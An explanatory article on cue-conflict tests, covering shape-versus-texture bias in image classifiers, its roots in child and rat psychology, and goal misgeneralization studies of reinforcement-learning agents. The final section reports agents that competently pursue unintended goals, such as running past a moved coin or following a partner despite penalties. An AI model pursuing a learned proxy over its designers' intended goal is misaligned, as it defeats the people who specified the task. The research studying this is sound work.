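# Cue-conflict tests for identifying which input cue drives a network's behavior

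## How a cue-conflict test works

A cue-conflict test is an experiment to find out which of two input properties drives a neural network's output when the two have always occurred together. For example, an image classifier, a network that assigns photographs to categories, may label a cat correctly because of its outline or its fur, and ordinary photographs of cats contain both. The experimenter gives the classifier an image with the outline of a cat and the surface of something else, then records whether the label matches the outline or the surface. Researchers have run such tests on image classifiers, agents that learn to play games for reward, and language models.

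Researchers disagree about what the results mean. One view is that the cue the output follows in the test is the one the network uses. Another is that the test mostly measures how the network responds to the odd inputs the experimenter had to build. A third is that a network can use several cues, and context determines which one drives its output.

A *cue* here is a property of the input, such as shape, texture, color or position, that predicts the right output. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018), the source of the most widely used test of this kind, uses "cue" for properties of objects and "feature" for what a network has learned internally. The distinction is useful because a cue can be present in an image without affecting the output.

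### Why training performance cannot settle the question

Suppose that every triangle in a set of training images is red and every trapezoid is orange. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on artificial images with perfect pairings like this. A network can reach full accuracy on them by using color, using shape, adding up evidence from both, or responding only to the combination of a particular shape with a particular color. All of these solutions produce the same outputs on the training images, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy or errors. Adding more images from the same source or holding some back for testing doesn't help, because those images contain the same pairing. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, which means that several solutions fit the training data equally well and differ only on new kinds of input.

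To learn which cues a network's output depends on, the experimenter has to change the cues and watch the output. Hermann and Lampinen instead trained a simple classifier to recover each cue from the network's internal activations, and found one cue of a pair much easier to recover than the other. But a cue may be recoverable whether or not the output depends on it.

### The steps of the test

The test begins with a network trained on inputs in which the two cues agree. The experimenter then builds *conflict inputs*, in which the cues point to different outputs. For a game-playing agent, this may only require moving a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. Conflicting photographs are harder to produce, since no real cat has the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues made their images by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the local statistics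 of another. They combined 160 pictures of objects on a white background with 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as airplane and truck, to make 1,280 images. The textures were patches of skin or fur for the animals and, for many man-made things, crowds of the same object, such as bottles side by side.

Next the experimenter records the output and must decide which answers to count. The networks in this experiment had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and chose among 1,000 classes. Geirhos and colleagues mapped these onto their 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to any restriction on the answers. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" is not on the list, the test counts the network as having recognized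 a cat.

The last step is a comparison with a baseline. A network that labels the cat with elephant skin "elephant" may be unable to recognize that cat's outline even without the conflicting texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ran five tests without cue conflict, using the original objects, greyscale versions, black silhouettes, edge drawings and textures alone. They used only object and texture pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Human volunteers classified the same images under instructions that favored neither cue.

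These baselines also help to explain why anyone bothers with conflict when it would seem easier to test each cue separately. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. It is tempting to conclude that they made little use of shape. But a black silhouette is *out of distribution*, that is, unlike the training images in a systematic way, and networks tend to do badly on such images whatever cue they use. Geirhos and colleagues name this confound themselves and give it as their reason for turning to conflict images, which keep more of the statistics of a natural photograph. (They are still not natural photographs, and much of the later criticism starts there.)

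### Four conditions

A fuller version of the design includes both single-cue tests and the conflict test. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) trained people and convolutional neural networks (the type of image network Geirhos and colleagues also tested) to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure was made of colored patches grouped into segments. The overall arrangement of the patches, or shape, predicted the category, and so did a second cue that varied by experiment: the location of one colored patch, the color of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the color of the whole figure. The researchers then tested both people and networks on four kinds of new figures.

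| Condition | How the input is made | What the condition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | Same pairing as in training, new figure | Whether the learner has mastered the task and can extend it to new inputs |
| Cues opposed | Shape of one category, second cue of another | Which cue the output follows when the two cannot both be right |
| First cue alone | Shape intact, second cue set to a value that predicts nothing | Whether shape is enough by itself |
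| Second cue alone | Segments scattered so that no coherent shape remains | Whether the second cue is enough by itself |

Malhotra and colleagues scored the first three conditions by the category of the shape and the last by the category of the second cue. In the order of the table, a learner that uses only shape should score high, high, high and low, and one that uses only the second cue should score high, low, low and high. A learner that uses both should score high in every condition except the opposed one, where its score should be intermediate.

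The conflict condition is hard to interpret without the others. With shape-based scoring, a low score when the cues conflict may mean that the network followed the second cue or that it guessed. A high score when only the second cue is present rules out guessing. The shape-alone condition can show that the network learned something about shape even when the conflict results suggest it learned nothing. In the experiments where both cues perfectly predicted the category, the network scored at or below chance by shape when the cues conflicted, but it scored above chance with shape alone in three of the four.

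People behaved differently. With the first three of the second cues, they scored high in the first three conditions and low in the fourth, and their accuracy on the second cue alone was 20% to 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five categories. When the second cue was the color of the whole figure, 12 of the 25 participants went mainly by shape and 13 mainly by color. Their average scores were middling in every condition except the first, which could be mistaken for each person blending the two cues. An average over several networks, or over several kinds of image shown to one network, can mislead in the same way.

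Testing each cue alone can sometimes show which one a network uses, without putting the cues in conflict. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a small network that learned three classes from images containing both a symbol and a pattern. The network scored 97% with both cues present, 96% on the pattern alone and 33% on the symbol alone, the same as guessing. A network of the same kind trained only on the symbols scored 100% on them, so the first network had not learned to use the symbol even though it was learnable.

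### Preference, sensitivity and reliance

The literature has not always distinguished between three quantities. *Preference under conflict* is how often the output follows one cue rather than the other on conflict inputs. *Cue sensitivity* is how well the network performs when only one cue is informative. *Reliance in training* is how much a cue contributed to the network's outputs on the training inputs, where the cues agreed.

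An invented classifier chooses between two categories, cat and elephant, by adding up points. Shape adds 1 point to the category it indicates, and texture adds 4. The classifier picks the category with more points.

On an ordinary cat, the two contributions add up to 5 in favor of "cat". On a cat with elephant skin, shape gives 1 point to "cat" and texture gives 4 to "elephant", so "elephant" wins by 3. Texture wins in the same way on every conflict input, so the measured preference for texture is 100%. With texture removed, shape still gives the correct answer, though only by 1 point. Either cue alone is therefore enough for perfect accuracy, even though texture decides every conflict.

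How much this classifier relied on texture in training depends on whether "output" means the score or the category. Texture supplied four fifths of the score, but the classifier would have chosen the same categories with either cue missing, so neither cue was necessary. A good part of the disagreement over these tests comes from people switching between the two meanings without saying so.

Changing the numbers shows how little the conflict result says by itself.

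| Contribution of shape and texture | Cues agree | Cues opposed | Shape alone | Texture alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 5, correct | texture ahead by 3 | 1, correct | 4, correct |
| 3.9 and 4 | 7.9, correct | texture ahead by 0.1 | 3.9, correct | 4, correct |
| 0 and 4 | 4, correct | texture ahead by 4 | 0, a guess | 4, correct |

All three classifiers follow texture on every conflict input, even though the second uses the two cues almost equally and the third does not use shape at all. If the experimenter records only the winning category, the conflict condition shows which cue contributes more but not by how much. Only the shape-alone condition distinguishes the third classifier from the other two. It cannot separate the first from the second, because accuracy does not depend on the size of the margin.

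The margin matters when the images are difficult. Suppose background clutter adds 2 points to the wrong category. The first classifier still gets ordinary images right, by 3 points, and still gets texture alone right, but with shape alone it is now 1 point short and fails. Whether removing texture lowers accuracy therefore depends on the images as well as the classifier, and the same network can appear independent of texture on clean images and dependent on it on cluttered ones.

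Malhotra and colleagues' study includes an example of the pattern in the first row of the table. They compared their human and artificial learners with an ideal statistical learner, a calculation that starts without any bias and uses all the evidence in the training images. It did well on shape alone and on the second cue alone, so it had learned both. But in the experiment where the second cue was a patch in a particular location, it followed the patch when the two cues conflicted. A patch in one of the locations that indicated a category also meant plain background in all the others, and together these outweighed the shape.

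The usual way to look for such cases in trained networks is a *removal test*, which degrades or deletes one cue and measures the loss of performance. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, smoothed away much of the texture in photographs and found that a standard ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy. Networks with that architecture usually follow texture on conflict images. Burgert and colleagues suggest that a cue may win a conflict because it is more salient in the image, even if ordinary recognition depends more on another cue. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, make the same distinction between preference and reliance, but they warn that a loss of accuracy also depends on how much useful information the alteration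 destroyed. A removal test therefore does not directly measure reliance in training either.

The conflict test is also more reliable on the invented classifier than it may be on a real network. The classifier adds the cues' contributions, which stay the same when the cues conflict, so the cue that wins is the one that contributed more in training. This isn't guaranteed in a network where the effect of texture depends on the shape it appears with.

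### The shape-bias score

Most studies of shape and texture report preference under conflict as a single number, the *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network tested on 100 conflict images might give the category of the shape on 24 of them, the category of the texture on 36, and some third category on the remaining 40. Its shape bias would be 24 / (24 + 36), or 40%. This calculation excludes the 40 answers that matched neither cue. Of all 100 answers, only 24% matched the shape.

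Leaving those answers out is reasonable if the aim is to compare how often the network follows each cue, but the score can then rest on a small part of the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4% on the same images and classified 65.8% of them by either shape or texture. Out of every 100 answers, about 14 followed shape, 52 followed texture, and 34 followed neither and were left out of the shape bias.

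A ratio also doesn't show how well a network performs. Kim and colleagues give the example of one network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2%, and another that gets 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first rarely identifies either cue. A network's shape bias can also rise without any improvement on shape if the network gets worse at texture. Shape bias is much easier to interpret when the paper also reports the share of answers that match neither cue and the accuracy on each cue alone.

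### Where the method came from

The term "shape bias" comes from research on how children learn words. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar wooden object and told them, "This is a dax." They then showed the children other objects that matched the first in shape, size or texture, and asked whether each was also a dax. Smith and Pereira (2009) recount in *Shape, Action, Symbolic Play, and Words* that the children extended the name to objects of the same shape, even ones 100 times the size of the original, but not to objects of a different shape. Cue-conflict tests of networks use the same logic. The first object alone doesn't show which property the children attach the name to, so the later objects match it in some properties and differ in others.

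Animal psychologists had arrived at the idea forty years earlier, while arguing about what a rat learns in a maze. Edward Tolman held that it learns where the food is, while followers of Clark Hull held that it learns a response, such as turning right at the junction. *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), a history of the dispute, describes how Tolman and his colleagues used a cross-shaped maze in 1946 to set two separate tasks. In one, the food stayed in the same place whichever end the rat started from, and in the other, the same turn always led to the food. The rats learned the first task much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that the disposition to go to a place was simpler than the disposition to make a particular turn.

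That experiment compared speeds of learning. Two years later, Hugh Blodgett and Kenneth McCutchan ran an experiment closer to the cue-conflict test. Throughout training, their rats started from the same arm and found the food in the same arm, so they could reach it either by going to the same place or by making the same turn. The only landmark was a reflective disc outside the maze. When the experimenters moved the disc to the other side of the room, most rats still made their usual turn. Critics later pointed out that a rat running toward a single disc may be responding to the disc itself, with no knowledge of a place. Newer versions keep many objects fixed around the maze and start the rat from the opposite arm.

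The results never converged on one answer. Rats tended to go by place in rooms full of landmarks and by turn in bare ones. In many experiments, rats tested with the same procedure went by place after a little training and by turn after a lot. Reviewing the evidence in 1957, Frank Restle concluded that "a rat in a maze will use all relevant cues", and that the weight of each cue depends on how much the surroundings offer and what the animal can perceive. He thought further attempts to prove that rats are either place learners or turn learners would be fruitless.

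## The case that the winning cue is the one an image classifier uses

In the 2010s, the usual account was that image classifiers recognize objects by shape, which Geirhos and colleagues call the shape hypothesis. On this account, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. Some evidence supported this, including visualizations of higher layers, which often showed parts of objects, and a 2017 finding by Samuel Ritter and colleagues that networks, like children, gave shape more weight than color. But networks could also classify pictures with scrambled parts and were bad at classifying sketches, which suggested that they relied on texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore proposed the texture hypothesis, that these networks rely more on surface patterns than on the overall shape of the object.

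The networks recognized greyscale photographs as well as color ones, so the loss of color does not explain their poor scores on silhouettes and edge drawings. But those scores might reflect either the missing texture or the unfamiliar look of such images. The researchers couldn't tell which cue the networks relied on by testing each cue alone, so they turned to cue conflict.

A conflict image contains evidence for two categories that the network can recognize, but the network can give only one answer. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this answer will match the cue the network relies on most. If they are right, the winning cue is also the one the network relies on most when it classifies ordinary images.

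### The images and the human comparison

The 16 categories allow 256 pairings of a shape with a texture, and the researchers made five images for each, choosing the source pictures at random, to get the 1,280 images. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category, as when a bicycle received a bicycle texture.

The four networks that had to recognize every source picture were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all standard convolutional networks published between 2012 and 2015. This check was needed because painting a cat with elephant skin tests nothing if the network doesn't recognize the skin as "elephant". The check is stronger for texture than for shape. The texture pictures showed that the networks could name a category from its texture, but the object photographs contained both shape and texture, so a network that ignored shape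 completely could have passed. A defender of the texture hypothesis can accept this, since a network that cannot recognize a cat by its outline isn't using the outline to classify it.

Ten people classified the conflict images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The noise was meant to limit feedback within the visual system, to make the comparison with these networks as fair as possible, since information passes through them in only one direction.

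| Who classified the images | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Like every shape-bias score, these are shares of the answers that matched one of the two cues, not of all answers.

In one example, ResNet-50's top three answers followed texture rather than shape. Given a patch of elephant skin, the network ranked Indian elephant first, then indri (a lemur), then black swan. Given a cat with that skin, it ranked the same three animals in the same order, although the cat's outline lowered its confidence in "elephant" from 81.4% to 63.9%.

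Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether the gap between people and networks came from the instructions or from their choice of networks. They told another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, and these people still leaned substantially toward shape. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also followed texture, as did one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. When the researchers instead created the conflict by filling an object's silhouette with a texture, people still went by shape, but the networks preferred texture less strongly. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly.

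### Small patches are enough for ImageNet

A network could hardly depend on texture if texture were a poor guide to the right label. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed how well a classifier can label images without any view of the whole object. Brendel and Bethge altered ResNet-50 to make networks called BagNets. In an ordinary convolutional network, many filters combine a 3×3 neighborhood of the layer below, so units in higher layers respond to larger regions of the image. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of these filters with 1×1 filters, which do not enlarge the region. Depending on the version, each unit in a BagNet responds to at most 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels of a 224×224 image.

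A BagNet scores each small patch for every class and averages the scores over the whole image. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so five unconnected wheels would give the network more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle does.

Even so, the version with 17×17 patches put the right class among its first five choices for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about as often as AlexNet. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, from patches showing fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench often hold it up for a photo.

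Ordinary networks behaved like BagNets in some respects. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that preserves local patterns but destroys their overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognize. Brendel and Bethge also covered up several patches of an image, one at a time and then together. If a network adds up separate pieces of evidence, the joint effect should equal the sum of the separate effects, and for VGG-16 it nearly did when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts of the image. VGG-16 also had the lowest shape share of the networks in the conflict test.

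The BagNet results show that a network can do well on ImageNet without learning the shape of anything large. This is evidence against dependence on *global* shape. It supports texture, in the narrower sense of a repeating surface pattern, less directly, because a local feature can also be a small shape, such as the beak BagNets use to recognize flamingos.

### Training on images with useless texture

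If networks follow texture because it predicts the label in ImageNet, training them on images where it doesn't should make them follow shape. Geirhos and colleagues built such a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434 and keeping the original label. A lemur might have the texture of a watercolor or an oil portrait, so texture no longer predicted "lemur". The style-transfer algorithm was different from the one used for the conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the test just by adapting to one algorithm's quirks.

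ResNet-50 trained on these images gave the shape's category in 81% of the conflict answers that matched either cue, up from 22%. Its architecture was unchanged, and its training started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. In many categories, its results were close to those of humans.

The researchers then tested ResNet-50 and the BagNets on both datasets. The figures below are the percentages of images for which the correct class was among the network's top five predictions.

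| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33×33 patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17×17 patches | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9×9 patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

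The BagNet results show that repainting the images worked as the researchers intended. The smallest BagNet scored 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% on the stylized images, even after training on them, so the drop came from small patches no longer carrying enough information, not from unfamiliarity. ResNet-50 still reached 79.0% on the stylized images, so it must have been combining information over larger distances. This is a reason, independent of the conflict test, to think that this network used larger structures, and the conflict test also gave it a high shape score. That agreement is probably the best evidence that the test tracks something about how a network learned to do its task.

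Geirhos and colleagues also tested how well training on one dataset transfers to another. A network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% accuracy on stylized images, where texture is uninformative, but one trained on stylized images reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs. They conclude that the preference for texture comes from the ImageNet training data and not from the design of the networks. They argue that a network has little reason to learn much else if texture is enough to get the labels right.

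The 82.6% is more convincing than the 16.4%. The 16.4% has the same weakness as the scores on sketches, since the network was trained on photographs and had never seen stylized images. ResNet-50's earlier training on ImageNet photographs is unlikely to explain most of the 82.6%. The BagNets had the same earlier training, and the smallest one scored only 10.9% on ordinary photographs after it was trained on stylized images.

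The experiment shows that changing the training data can reverse which cue wins, and that ResNet-50 can use shape. It is less direct evidence about the ordinary ImageNet network. That network could do well using local patterns and followed texture when the cues disagreed, but shape may still have contributed when they agreed. Later experiments that remove texture, such as those by Burgert and colleagues, suggest that it did.

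### Scores since 2019

The 2019 scores describe older networks, and many later models follow shape far more often than the original four. The test is still used, and Kim and colleagues, who criticize its images and scoring, still call it the de facto standard in 2026.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a very large image model, and 60% for a version of OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier, reached 99%, slightly above the 96% for humans.

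Models that answer questions about images fall in between. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed such models the conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one. Most of the models followed shape more often than texture, at rates from 52.9% to 73.8%. The models included commercial systems that are now several generations old.

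The highest shape-bias scores for an ordinary network trained to classify come from a method that imitates how human eyesight develops. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began training with blurred, low-contrast, nearly colorless images and gradually improved them to match the vision of a 25-year-old. On a dataset of 1.5 million images, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 34% to as much as 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (65.0% against 63.0%). A version that reached 83% lost about four points of accuracy.

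| Model | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet training | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet training | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, developmental training | 70% to 90% | Lu and colleagues |
| Question-answering models | 53% to 74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60% | Wolff and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred test images | 96% | Wolff and colleagues |
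| ViT-22B | 87% | Wolff and colleagues |
| Imagen as a classifier | 99% | Wolff and colleagues |

Papers on newer training methods still use the test as evidence of success. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that vision models trained with guidance from language shift toward shape on a conflict set built from a smaller dataset related to ImageNet. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift for networks trained to favor edges. Its claim is more careful than that of Geirhos and colleagues, because it describes a shift in preference toward shape without inferring that the networks rely less on texture.

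The two OpenCLIP rows in the table are a good reason for that care. Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images, which removes fine texture, and the score rose from 60% to 96% without any retraining. Blurring also raised an ordinary ResNet-101 to 80%, about the score ResNet-50 reached with stylized training. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) masked the background texture in the conflict images and found that ordinary networks gained about as much as they would have from stylized training. All these networks had already learned to recognize many of the shapes, but texture had been winning when the two cues conflicted.

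Blurring may also explain Imagen's score. Earlier work suggested that learning to generate images might make a model see more like a person. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen shrinks every image to 64×64 pixels before classifying it. When they shrank OpenCLIP's images to that size and enlarged them again, its shape bias rose to 91%.

### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues also claimed that a network that uses shape should cope better with damaged images, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb a texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. If this were generally true, it would support their reading of the test, because the score would predict performance on images without a cue conflict.

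The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet did better than the ordinary one on nearly all the distortions in their main robustness test, including noise and changes of contrast, but it did worse on blurred images. Their other results are less favorable to the explanation.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy, first choice | Object detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
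| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The last column averages the error over 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, a standard robustness benchmark. The network whose shape bias had risen to 81% did no better on this benchmark than the ordinary one. The improvements came from training on ordinary and stylized images together. Greater variety in the training images would explain these improvements at least as well as a preference for shape.

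*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) separated the two explanations by comparing training on stylized images with training on edge maps. The edge maps raised shape bias more but did not consistently improve robustness, so a higher shape bias is not enough to make a network robust.

Larger comparisons have found no general link either. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. The clearest pattern was that networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. A higher shape bias correlated moderately with better recognition of cartoons, sketches and similar images, but only in some of the networks. Among networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors),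 those with a shape bias near 50% did best on these images and against the attacks. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that as shape bias rose, networks usually got better at recognizing images in a changed style but worse at recognizing noisy ones.

The relation between shape bias and ordinary accuracy depends on which networks the researcher compares. Kim and colleagues found that networks that prefer texture are more accurate when the architecture is the same and the training varies, but networks that prefer shape are more accurate when the training is the same and the architecture varies. When they reduced the numerical precision of trained ResNets step by step, accuracy fell and shape bias rose.

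The developmental training of Lu and colleagues is the best recent case for a link between shape bias and robustness. Under severe noise, blur or bad weather, their network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one. Under one strong adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. When they trained networks on each part of the program separately, the gradual increase in contrast did most to raise both shape bias and robustness. The two can clearly improve together, but the training also exposed the network to degraded images, which may have made it robust independently of its shape bias.

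Lu and colleagues also tested whether networks could identify abstract shapes formed by the layout of a natural scene. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the images, and their most shape-biased network named it in 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images named it in only 14.3%, although such networks have some of the highest shape-bias scores.

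## The same case for trained agents whose goal is moved

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. If the rewarded object always sits in the same place during training, the agent can earn full reward by heading for either the object or the place. Moving the object creates a cue-conflict test between the object's appearance and its usual position.

The best-known tests of this kind are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues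 conclude that the agents had learned to move right, not to get the coin. Geirhos and colleagues drew the same inference about texture, but the evidence from CoinRun is better in one respect.

### Why a competent agent is easier to interpret

A classifier gives only one answer to a conflict image, which doesn't show whether the network still works properly. An agent has to take a long series of suitable actions to get through a level, so if it dodges the enemies and clears the obstacles but ends up in the wrong place, its skills evidently still work. Moving a coin also leaves the rest of the level looking as it did in training, whereas style transfer changes the whole surface of an object.

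Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, often with a partner that visited them in the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is weak evidence about which cue it used. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully, collected repeated penalties and scored far below a random agent. The penalties were part of the agent's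 input, so it had the information it needed to stop following, but the partner's path clearly outweighed that feedback.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal version of the distinction. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each observation without reference to any goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the path. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula than under the second.

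The researchers tested this on simulated paths in a 20-by-20 grid, where each accessible square was a possible goal. In the table, smaller numbers in the middle columns mean more probable paths.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of a goal-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
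| New starting point, random moves until the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation distinguishes an agent that goes to the wrong place from one that is lost. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. For CoinRun, they had to judge by watching the agents.

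*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition also sets no threshold for what counts as little reward. This matters in CoinRun, where an agent that runs to the right picks up many coins on the way. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task well. Without that condition, an agent that cannot reach a moved coin would look the same as one that is not trying to reach it.

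### The four environments

Langosco and colleagues built four tests by modifying games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates new levels. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, too many to memorize, and behaved consistently when the researchers repeated training from different random starting points.

| Environment | Source of reward | In training | In the test | What the agent usually did |
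|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line, both in random places | Went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

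The maze with cheese repeats the CoinRun test in a setting where running in one direction isn't enough. The walls differ from maze to maze, so the agent has to find a new route to the corner each time. (A similar maze agent that other researchers studied later does sometimes go to the cheese.)

In both of these tests, a visual cue competes with a position. The maze with a line rules out position as a cue, because the line appeared in random places during training. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which had the right color, and a red line, which had the right shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This figure excludes mazes where the agent could reach the gem only by going through the red line, and the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner. The margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points, so chance does not explain the preference.

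It is less clear what the 89% is a preference for. The result comes from one pair of objects, and according to a later reanalysis, such agents respond to a single channel of the color image, not to color in general. Unlike in CoinRun, neither choice is wrong in itself, because the training reward didn't determine whether the agent was supposed to collect lines or yellow things. Going to the gem is an error only if the designer wanted lines.

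Keys and chests differs from the other three because the two cues never matched perfectly. Opening a chest requires a key and uses it up, and only opening chests earns reward. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is a good strategy. In the test, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This is good evidence that the sight of a key attracts the agent whether or not the key would help it, because an agent that was only overcautious about running out would have no reason to try to reach keys it already had.

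### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects overstates how much the coins drive its behavior. The natural control is to make the coin invisible, keeping the levels and the agent's skills the same, and count how often the agent still hits it.

Langosco and colleagues used this invisible-coin baseline to estimate how an agent that ignores coins would score. They counted a level as goal misgeneralization if the agent reached the end without getting the coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level did this less often than the baseline. The coin apparently had some effect on its behavior, although the agent generally ran past it.

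Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory. They trained agents from ten random starting points and tested them on 1,000 episodes. The agents again went to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. This time, however, they earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they picked up coins only by accident.

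The two studies used different agents, which may be the whole explanation, but they also measured different things. Langosco and colleagues' count falls whenever the agent fails to reach the end, so a misplaced coin that made the agent hesitate, get stuck or run into an enemy would lower it even if the agent collected no more coins than before. Shah and colleagues' measure depends only on the coins collected. The lower count therefore shows that a visible coin changed the agent's behavior, but it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to get the coin.

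Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* the same way Langosco and colleagues did, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A comparison policy that picked at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right collected it in 55.50%.

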